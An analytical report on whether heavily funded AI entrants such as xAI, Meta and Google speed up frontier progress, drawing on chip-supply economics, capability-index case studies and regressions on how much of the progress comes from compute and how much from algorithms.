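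GPT-5 is the clearest example of how this can happen. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely trained it on less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though the company's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Until 2024, most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on post-training, in which they refine it. OpenAI could use less compute for GPT-5 because new methods for training models to reason had made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training.

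OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have required more experiments and more of the right training data, and competitors were pressuring it to release something soon. It spent its additional compute on learning how to use the methods rather than on one very large run.

Scarce chips also made a very large run hard to justify, because it would have taken chips away from other work. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from autumn 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more, so it would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also had to serve its users and run experiments, and he did not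 expect a run of that size until 2027. By the end of 2025, however, OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and 200,000 chips would have been only about an eighth of the total. From then on, the size of its largest run depended less on how many chips it had and more on what else it wanted to do with them.

Epoch AI expects the lag to be temporary. Developers could multiply post-training compute quickly while it was a small part of the total, but once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, any further increase makes the whole run larger.

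### When budgets grow faster than factories

A new entrant with a large budget still has to obtain chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and three companies make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory they use. New factories for either take years to build and equip. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing a gigawatt of power, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces, takes about two years to build.

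Electricity may be the hardest part to expand. If past trends continued, the leading supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, which Pilz and colleagues say is more than any existing industrial facility uses. They expect power to become the main constraint, though companies could spread a training run over several sites. Spending more can overcome some delays, but not all. xAI ran Colossus on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply enough power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. But Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its spending guidance for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

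When chips are scarce, a new entrant's spending can raise prices and divert chips from existing buyers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose chipmakers sell a million AI chips a year at $30,000 each, for a total of $30 billion. An entrant then spends another $30 billion, and chipmakers raise output by 30%. Buyers now spend $60 billion on 1.3 million chips, so the price rises to about $46,000. The entrant gets 650,000 chips, but only 300,000 of these are additional. The other 350,000 would have gone to the existing buyers.

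Spending has doubled in this example, but computation has grown by only 30%. If frontier training compute also rises by 30%, and would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, the one-off gain saves about two months, compared with five if compute had doubled. The gain may be smaller still, because a leading laboratory that used to buy 500,000 chips with its $15 billion now gets 325,000. If the entrant uses its chips less well than the leader would have, the frontier could advance more slowly than before. And if chipmakers had been planning to raise output by 30% anyway, the entrant adds no chips and only raises the price for everyone.

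Real chipmakers ration part of their output through waiting lists instead of raising prices that far. Rental prices adjust more freely, and their 30% rise in early 2026 is the best evidence that buyers have been bidding against one another. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 also suggests a tight market. If the $15 billion a year covered only Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3.00 for Chinese laboratories' training a year or so earlier. The deal also includes part of Colossus 2, so the actual price is lower, but Epoch AI still suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

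### Supply that follows demand

The example covers a single year, but demand that lasts longer gives suppliers a reason to expand. Alphabet reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. A supplier with orders like that can build a factory or power plant with much less fear of unsold output.

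Output has risen much faster than in the example. In 2025 the hyperscalers' capital spending grew about 70%, and the amount of newly installed AI compute was 2.7 times that of 2024. Part of the increase came from better chips, as Nvidia's Blackwell generation replaced older ones, but manufacturers also made more chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Because the newer ones were more powerful, the computing power it delivered doubled between the two quarters.

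Supply responded fastest at the start of the boom. Epoch AI estimates that additions to computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, before settling at 2.5-fold a year. AI chips were then a smaller part of the industry's output, so manufacturers probably found it easier to switch capacity to them from other products. New entrants are ordering from an industry that already devotes far more of its best factories to AI. Growth may have slowed again since 2024, but the evidence is too weak to rule out chance or a pause between chip generations.

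Better use of existing chips relieves some of the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Even so, it finds that demand for AI models' output appears to be growing much faster than supply.

On balance, the evidence suggests that chip supply responds to spending after a delay, rather than being fixed. In the first months, extra money mainly moves chips between buyers, but over two or three years it also leads to more chips being made. An entrant that keeps spending therefore adds more computation than one that makes a single large purchase.

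Companies' ability to keep spending is less certain than it was. The five hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing at about 70% a year, but their operating cash flow at only about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow, meaning they invested more cash than their operations brought in. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and the five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet then lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day after its October results, as The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* reports. Further growth in spending now depends on outside investors, who could stop funding it in less time than a chipmaker needs to build a factory.

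### Spending without the entrants

These figures don't show how much the companies would have spent without the race to scale up AI. Their capital spending quadrupled between 2015 and 2020, mostly to serve cloud customers. Another quadrupling would have taken it to about $373 billion in 2025, not far below the actual $410 billion. If that trend would have continued anyway, the AI boom made little difference to the total until 2026, when the companies plan to spend some $240 billion more than the $490 billion the trend implies. But such growth was unlikely to last without a new reason to build. If spending had instead grown 15% a year after 2020, it would have reached only $218 billion in 2026, and the boom would account for more than $500 billion of the spending planned for that year. The earlier spending also went mostly to ordinary servers, which are of little use for training large models.

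Estimating the effect of a single entrant is even harder. xAI's Colossus was the first site on Epoch AI's list to reach 200,000 H100-equivalents, in February 2025. The second, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed that level in June. If xAI had never existed and everyone else had acted the same, the milestone would have come four months later. But other companies would have bought some of xAI's chips, which might have shortened the delay, and they might have built more slowly without xAI to compete with, which would have lengthened it.

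A larger stock of chips also doesn't guarantee a more capable model. xAI used more compute to train Grok 4 than any other developer is known to have used on a model, yet Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. GPT-5 had a smaller training run than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks. OpenAI's growing budget for experiments may have made that possible, or the budget may just have been growing when its researchers found new methods that would have worked on a smaller one too.

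## Case studies: what happened when well-funded laboratories entered

Google, xAI and Meta have each spent billions of dollars trying to catch up with the leading AI laboratories. Only Google has overtaken them on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It did so twice, and neither lead lasted much more than three weeks. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with far less computing power, came about as close to the leaders as xAI did with its first very large model.

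On the ECI, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to a little under four weeks of progress. The scores in the table come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. Each gap is the difference in score from the highest-scoring model already available.

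| Model | Developer | Release | ECI score | Points below the record | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | May 2024 | 127.2 | 1.6 | unknown |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.0 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 139.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 144.6 | new record | unknown |
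| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 133.0 | 11.6 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 146.9 | 0.6 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 153.1 | new record | unknown |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 152.6 | 6.0 | unknown |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 149.2 | 12.5 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | August 2026 | 155.2 | 7.3 | unknown |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | August 2026 | 156.2 | 6.3 | unknown |
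| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | DeepSeek | August 2026 | 155.2 | 7.3 | unknown |

Small differences between scores mean little. Grok 4's 90% confidence interval runs from 145.3 to 148.5, so its gap of 0.6 points is effectively a tie. Epoch AI also sometimes recalculates the index. Muse Spark scored two points higher in the June 2026 data than in September's.

### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and in April 2023 Google announced that it would merge its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. According to Branwen's later notes in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered the merger because of ChatGPT and told the new laboratory to concentrate on Gemini, a competing language model. Branwen adds that this ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single model for many tasks, from games to robotics. He is an outside commentator,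 but the dates fit his account.

The first Gemini models came out in December 2023. Gemini 1.5 Pro had passed GPT-4's score by May 2024 at the latest, but OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which scored slightly higher, a day before the version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Epoch AI scored. An improved Gemini 1.5 Pro became the best conventional language model that September, 22 months after ChatGPT's launch, but OpenAI had released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, twelve days earlier. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. The small o1-mini scored four points more than Google's new model.

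Google took the overall record in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28 months after ChatGPT's release. By Epoch AI's dates, it led for 16 days, until OpenAI released o3, which OpenAI had announced in December 2024. Google led again for 23 days in November and December 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro. In August 2026, its best score was 157.1, five points below the record. That score came from Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, so it may understate what the laboratory can do.

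Google started with more chips and researchers than any other entrant and had trained PaLM before ChatGPT existed, yet it still needed more than two years to catch up with OpenAI. OpenAI caused part of the delay by changing methods just as Google caught up with the old ones.

### xAI

Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023 with no earlier models to build on. Grok-2, released in August 2024, took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, somewhat more than GPT-4. xAI then trained Grok 3 in its Colossus data centre with more than ten times as much compute. (Epoch AI estimates 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in one table and 4.6 × 10^26 in another.) Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and scored 3.6 points below OpenAI's o1. By the time xAI opened it to software developers in April, it was 5.6 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

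Grok 4 nearly closed that gap in July 2025, two years after xAI's launch. GPT-5 came out four weeks later and scored three points higher. xAI has not come as close since. Grok 4.5 was 8.6 points below the record in July 2026, and Grok 4.6, a month later, scored about the same as a model OpenAI had released in February.

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer in 2025 that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy," he said. Some observers suspected, without citing figures, that Grok 4 lacked methods that other laboratories had found through experiments. The scores are consistent with this. A very large training run brought xAI level with the leaders once, but the leaders then improved faster than xAI.

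### Meta's fall and partial recovery

Meta was closer to the frontier in 2024 than it has been since. Llama 3.1-405B was one point below the record in July 2024, but the Llama 4 models of April 2025 were very disappointing. Maverick, the better of the two that Epoch AI scored, was almost 12 points below the record and no better than a model DeepSeek had released more than three months earlier.

Meta had plenty of chips but used few of them to train Maverick. Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventeenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B.

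In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out ten months later. In a year, Meta's best score rose by 19.5 points and the record rose by 14, so Meta roughly halved its gap to the record.

The next two versions did not narrow the gap further. Muse Spark 1.1 was 8.2 points below the record in July 2026, and Muse Spark 1.2 was 7.3 points below it in August. Meta's case suggests that a company with plenty of money and chips can close much of the gap within a year of hiring a new team. Closing the rest seems to take longer because the leaders are improving too.

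### DeepSeek and the newest laboratories

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 scored slightly higher than Grok 3, which came out four weeks later and took about 100 times as much compute to train. The confidence intervals for their scores overlap, so neither model was clearly better.

The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek because R1 was trained to reason. xAI's own Grok-3 mini, at high reasoning effort, scored two points more than the full-sized Grok 3. But the March 2025 version of V3, DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, scored only two points below Grok 3 and used about a hundredth of the compute.

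DeepSeek built R1 by giving V3 further training. By Epoch AI's estimates, this added only about 6% to the compute but raised the score from 133.1 to 139.7. Anyone who learned how to do this could gain the equivalent of nearly six months of progress at the frontier's current pace with very little additional compute. However, the compute figures cover only the models' training, not any compute DeepSeek used on experiments to develop the method.

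When DeepSeek released R1, it was three points below o1, which had been out for a month. DeepSeek then fell behind. Its V4-Pro of April 2026 took nearly three times as much compute as R1 but did not quite match GPT-5, which was more than eight months old. The improved version of August 2026 recovered much of the lost ground. DeepSeek probably fell behind partly because reinforcement learning was cheap when R1 came out and the leading laboratories then spent far more on it.

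Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek's, lagged the best closed models by about four months in Epoch AI's data for 2026. By August 2026 the best models from xAI, Meta and DeepSeek were within one point of each other, even though DeepSeek relied mostly on good methods and the other two could spend far more on computation.

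Some more recent entrants also have models on the index. Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in 2025, released two models called Inkling in July 2026. The better one scored 150.2, about what GPT-5 had scored eleven months earlier. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June 2026, scored 143.1. Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July, higher than any model from xAI or Meta. Abu Dhabi's state-backed Technology Innovation Institute built Falcon-180B in 2023, which scored 14 points below GPT-4. Epoch AI's table lists no models from the institute since May 2024.

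### Who has held the record

GPT-4 held the record for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was o1's, at 98 days.

Epoch AI's September data also lists 17 record-holders after GPT-4, though not exactly the same ones. OpenAI made twelve of them, Anthropic three and Google two. In eight of the 17 changes OpenAI replaced its own model, and in the other nine the lead passed from one company to another. OpenAI then regained the record from Anthropic with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A later count by Globaia, an organisation that charts global trends, puts the record at 174 and the number of changes between laboratories at twelve.

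Rapid turnover is weak evidence of faster progress. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and some increases are well within the margin of error. For example, GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 as the record-holder with a score 0.3 points higher. A company that releases a slightly better model every two months will produce more record-holders than one that releases a much better model once a year, even if both improve at the same rate.

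Training at the largest scale has also remained rare. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted the notable models each year that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. The historical median was three, and the count had grown by only about 11% a year since 2010.

### Whether progress became faster

The record score started to rise faster in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to record scores from December 2021 to December 2025 and let the data determine where they met. In the best fit, they met in April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines did better than one in 90% of the samples by one standard statistical criterion and in about 80% by another.

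The date of the break is less certain than the increase, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The data also lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132 points in May 2024, but Epoch AI's newer table lists the May version at 127 and the September version at 133. The higher May score may have made the break appear a few months too early.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. One straight line for conventional models and another for reasoning models described all three best. Reasoning models jumped to a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. On the ECI, the jump in September 2024 was nearly five points, or about nine months of progress at the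 earlier rate. Epoch AI also checked that more frequent releases had not caused the apparent acceleration.

Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, which comes from a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each task and cannot use outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on. Also, only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The measures on which progress did speed up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on other kinds of work may have accelerated less.

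*General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, raises a more basic objection. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine what a point means, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. The available benchmarks also depend on what models could do when people designed them, which could make a steady trend look like an acceleration.

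METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem because it measures tasks by how long they take people. In METR's January 2026 update, the horizon at a 50% success rate was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours that spring.

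METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. The January update put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 (3.6-fold growth a year), but only 89 days since 2024 (17-fold growth a year). Later estimates by other organisations are mostly about four months, or eightfold growth a year.

These numbers have wide margins of error. An earlier METR estimate for o3 was 91 minutes, with an interval from 46 to 163. For the January update, METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, and in March a correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The estimates are therefore evidence that progress accelerated in 2024 and 2025, but they can't be used to determine whether it sped up again in 2026.

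### Reasoning models or competition

Meta's new laboratory and Grok 3 both came after the change in trend, so they can hardly have caused it. Google's merger, xAI's launch and the surge of investment that followed ChatGPT came before it, so competition may have had some effect, but reasoning models explain the change better. DeepSeek's results demonstrate this directly, since a little reasoning training raised an existing model's score by more than six points.

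OpenAI, the leader, introduced the method behind reasoning models before any of the entrants did. It released o1-preview in September 2024. Google had an experimental reasoning model by December, DeepSeek by January, and xAI and Anthropic by February. The entrants helped the method spread and may have helped improve it. OpenAI may have searched harder for a new method because Google and Anthropic were catching up, but the release dates don't show whether it did.

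AI assistance with the laboratories' own research is a less likely explanation for the 2024 change. In METR's earlier measurements, o1-preview's time horizon was 22 minutes, too short for it to take over much of a researcher's work. Such assistance could matter much more for progress in 2026, when the longest horizons had reached about half a working week.

The cases show most clearly how quickly a well-funded laboratory can get near the frontier. xAI took two years starting from nothing, Google took a little longer from a much stronger position, and Meta took ten months to recover half of what it had lost. The cases are much weaker evidence of how fast the leaders would have moved without these competitors, which nobody can observe.

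A rough estimate of each entrant's direct effect on the ECI record comes from removing its models and assuming that everyone else would have released the same models on the same days. Without xAI, Meta or DeepSeek, the record would have been identical, since none of them ever held it. Without Google, a model as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro would have arrived 16 days later, and one as good as Gemini 3 Pro 23 days later. Anthropic, a startup founded in 2021, had a larger effect. Without its Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a score of 130 would have come 12 weeks later.

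These delays are short, but they don't measure any effect the entrants had on other laboratories, whether by spurring them on or by taking researchers and chips from them.

### How rivals reacted

Google's response to ChatGPT is the best example of one company's product changing another's plans. Google reorganised its research and dropped other work to build Gemini. But in this case the established leader in AI research was reacting to OpenAI's success, and there is less evidence that later entrants changed the leaders' plans.

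On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later. It had already said in December that it planned to release o3-mini around the end of January, so R1 probably did not change that date.

Gemini 3 Pro provoked a stronger reaction from OpenAI. In early December 2025, two weeks after the model's release, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and told them to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of projects such as advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks. The company said it had been working on the model for months, so the memo may have changed the release date by a few weeks at most. Moving staff from advertising to the core product could have had a longer-lasting effect, though at least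 as much on the quality of ChatGPT as on the capability of future models.

Competition may even have delayed the next increase in scale, because pressure from rivals was one reason OpenAI used a smaller training run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Josh You told Transformer that he believed OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at programming than a smaller Claude model, which would have been "a big disaster" from its point of view. OpenAI gave customers a better model sooner instead of waiting another year to build a much larger one, which put off the kind of training run that a scale-first strategy would have called for.

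## Statistical studies: how much progress comes from compute

A rich institution can buy chips directly, but to get a better training method it has to hire researchers, pay for their experiments and wait for results that may not come. The effect of its spending therefore depends on how much of AI progress comes from compute.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They collected 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. They then fitted this equation:

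ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score, adjusted for guessing, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, so a given increase in it raises the score less near 0% or 100% than in the middle. δ is the same for all models from one period, so it captures improvements that spread through the whole industry. ν is the same for all models from one developer and captures whatever that developer does better or worse than others. ε is what remains for the individual model.

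In the fitted equation, multiplying compute by ten raises the log-odds by 0.789. Moving from the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) to the last (July 2024 to March 2025) raises them by 0.692, the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789) = 7.5. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the shared gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.5 a year, the same rate that Whitfill and colleagues used. All of the gain appears between the first period and the middle one.

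Efficiency also differs between developers. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Part of Microsoft's advantage probably comes from its small Phi models, which it trained largely on text written by bigger models, and the study doesn't count the compute used to train and run those bigger models. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the margins of error are almost as large as the estimated advantages, so it isn't clear from the data that they use compute any better than small developers. Among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

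### The choice of frontier models

The 80–90% figure comes from comparing two models. Llama 2 70B had the best score in the first period, 30.2%, and GPT-4.5 had the best in the last, 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.5 between the two models, and the growth in compute would by itself have raised it by 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the companies added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 did poorly for its compute, which lowered the total by 1.3.

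Published estimates put compute's share of performance at 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. These percentages depend on where the count of compute starts. The published coefficients reproduce them if the count starts at about 10^18 FLOP, but give about 62% and 84% if it starts at 10^21 FLOP.

A bigger problem is that Llama 2 was not at the frontier. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, trained with about 26 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate. The compute figure for the endpoint, GPT-4.5 (about 4 × 10^27 FLOP), comes from the website LifeArchitect, whose estimates Mertens and colleagues describe as very uncertain. It is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. If GPT-4 is the starting point and GPT-4.5 took no more compute than Grok 4, compute grew at most 24-fold. In the regression, compute would then account for about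 1.1 and shared progress for 0.7, or roughly 60% and 40% of their sum.

Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without LifeArchitect's numbers. The comparison then ends with DeepSeek's V3, and compute contributes 1.5 to a rise that should be 1.8, judging by the two scores. (The paper gives a total of 2.5, which matches neither the scores nor the sum of its components.) But the paper puts V3's compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times what Epoch AI's figures imply, probably because the formula 6ND counts every parameter, while V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. With Epoch AI's figure and the same coefficient, compute would contribute about 0.5 of the 1.8.

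The study shows that more compute is reliably associated with higher scores, and a repeat with a mathematics test gave similar results. But the claim that compute explains nearly all progress at the frontier depends on a few compute figures that are probably far too high.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

An earlier study estimated that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the methods responsible.

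The researchers began with ablation experiments, removing or replacing one component of a model at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains together gives a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer. When the researchers combined the changes in one model, the gain was only 7.9-fold.

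They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, the LSTM's loss was proportional to C^(−0.067) and the transformer's to C^(−0.093), where C is training compute. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The ratio of the two is proportional to C^0.39, so the transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one.

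These curves give a total gain of 3,360-fold when extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model of 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP). The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, Chinchilla's better balance of text and parameters contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the gain. Both give larger gains in large models than in small ones.

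*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, gives an example of how this can mislead. Suppose that transformers were N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025, and that nobody invented any new algorithms in between. A study that measures progress from the LSTM would still report a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, or 39% a year, even though all of it came from larger training runs.

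The 3,360-fold figure is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments on eight V100 chips over three days, then extrapolated to at least ten thousand times the compute of their largest runs. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction could put the total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves held fixed at a point within the experimental range. They also did not test changes to the training data or anything invented after 2023.

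Other evidence does support the idea that some algorithmic gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold and found that it grew with compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the most important innovations DeepSeek used worked best at scale.

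### What a larger training run adds

Forethought also compared progress with and without growth in compute, using the higher figures in the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Methods became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, but would have become only 155 times as efficient if compute had stayed fixed at 10^18 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the measured progress in methods therefore depended on larger training runs.

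If that holds for the 3.5-fold annual gain, an entrant that makes the final training run ten times larger saves about 13 months, compared with under 10 months if methods improve regardless of scale. If all of the gain depended on scale, the entrant would save the full 17 months that the formula for compute alone gives. The saving is larger when more of the gain depends on scale because, without the entrant, everyone else would have taken longer to reach the same level. The larger model itself is no better than the scaling laws for today's methods predict.

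These numbers apply to the next decade only if it resembles the last. Almost all of the 155-fold gain at fixed compute comes from the invention of the transformer, which can't be repeated. The benefit of scale also depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of the same modern mixture-of-experts transformers grows by 63% a year when LSTMs are the reference and not at all when ordinary transformers are.

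Small laboratories gain much less from these methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms might have become only about 20 times as efficient in a decade, which is less than hardware improved. Money for scale therefore gives an entrant a second advantage, because methods that everyone already knows become more valuable at larger scale.

More compute may also make good methods easier to find. In a small experiment, a method that would be very valuable at scale can look like a minor improvement or even a step backwards. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". But people disagree about how much compute discovery takes. One reader of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* on the forum LessWrong objected that the three largest advances it discusses all began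 in tiny experiments. Both sides could be right, because an idea can come from a small experiment and still need a bigger one before a company will risk a large training run on it.

### Why estimates of progress in methods differ

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found faster progress in methods than most earlier work. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and related it to training compute F:

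capability = k · ln(F) + b

The slope k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To separate the two, the study estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe. It then measured how fast b rose among frontier models. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

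The result depends heavily on which model family k is taken from. Using Llama 2 gives a fourfold gain a year, using Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain, and the full range runs from 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold. If larger models in a family are only slightly better than smaller ones, the equation attributes more of the progress over time to methods. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. They also lacked the data to test whether gains depend on scale, so they had to assume that the gains don't.

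Their results also imply that compute accounts for a little under half of progress at the frontier. On their scale, the best models' capability rose by 0.55 points a year, and better methods would have raised it by about 0.3 with compute held fixed. The range is wide, since methods could have contributed as little as 0.1 points or as much as 0.5. But the central estimate for compute isn't far from the 60% that Mertens and colleagues' regression gives with more plausible compute figures. Roughly half is a better guess for compute's share than 80–90%.

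| Study | What it compares | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Training recipes and data of 2019 and 2025, at 10^19 FLOP | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTMs and the methods of 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.1-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Compute for a given MMLU-Pro score, shared gain only | about 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a given capability, from frontier models | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |

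Much of the disagreement comes from what each study holds fixed. Among the main developers in Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold in about two years. This drop is much larger than the 7.5-fold shared gain because it tracks the most efficient small models. Companies often produce such models by distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger one's output. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, but the larger model has to be trained first, so it does little to extend the frontier. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason.

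Data is another source of disagreement, because most studies count better data as progress in methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the two separately by training small models on combinations of recipes and text collections from different years. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while the same change in model recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. They caution that large models may benefit less from careful filtering. They also think research on model design was useful mainly because it made very large training runs possible, by preventing failures and reducing memory use, which a measure of efficiency doesn't capture.

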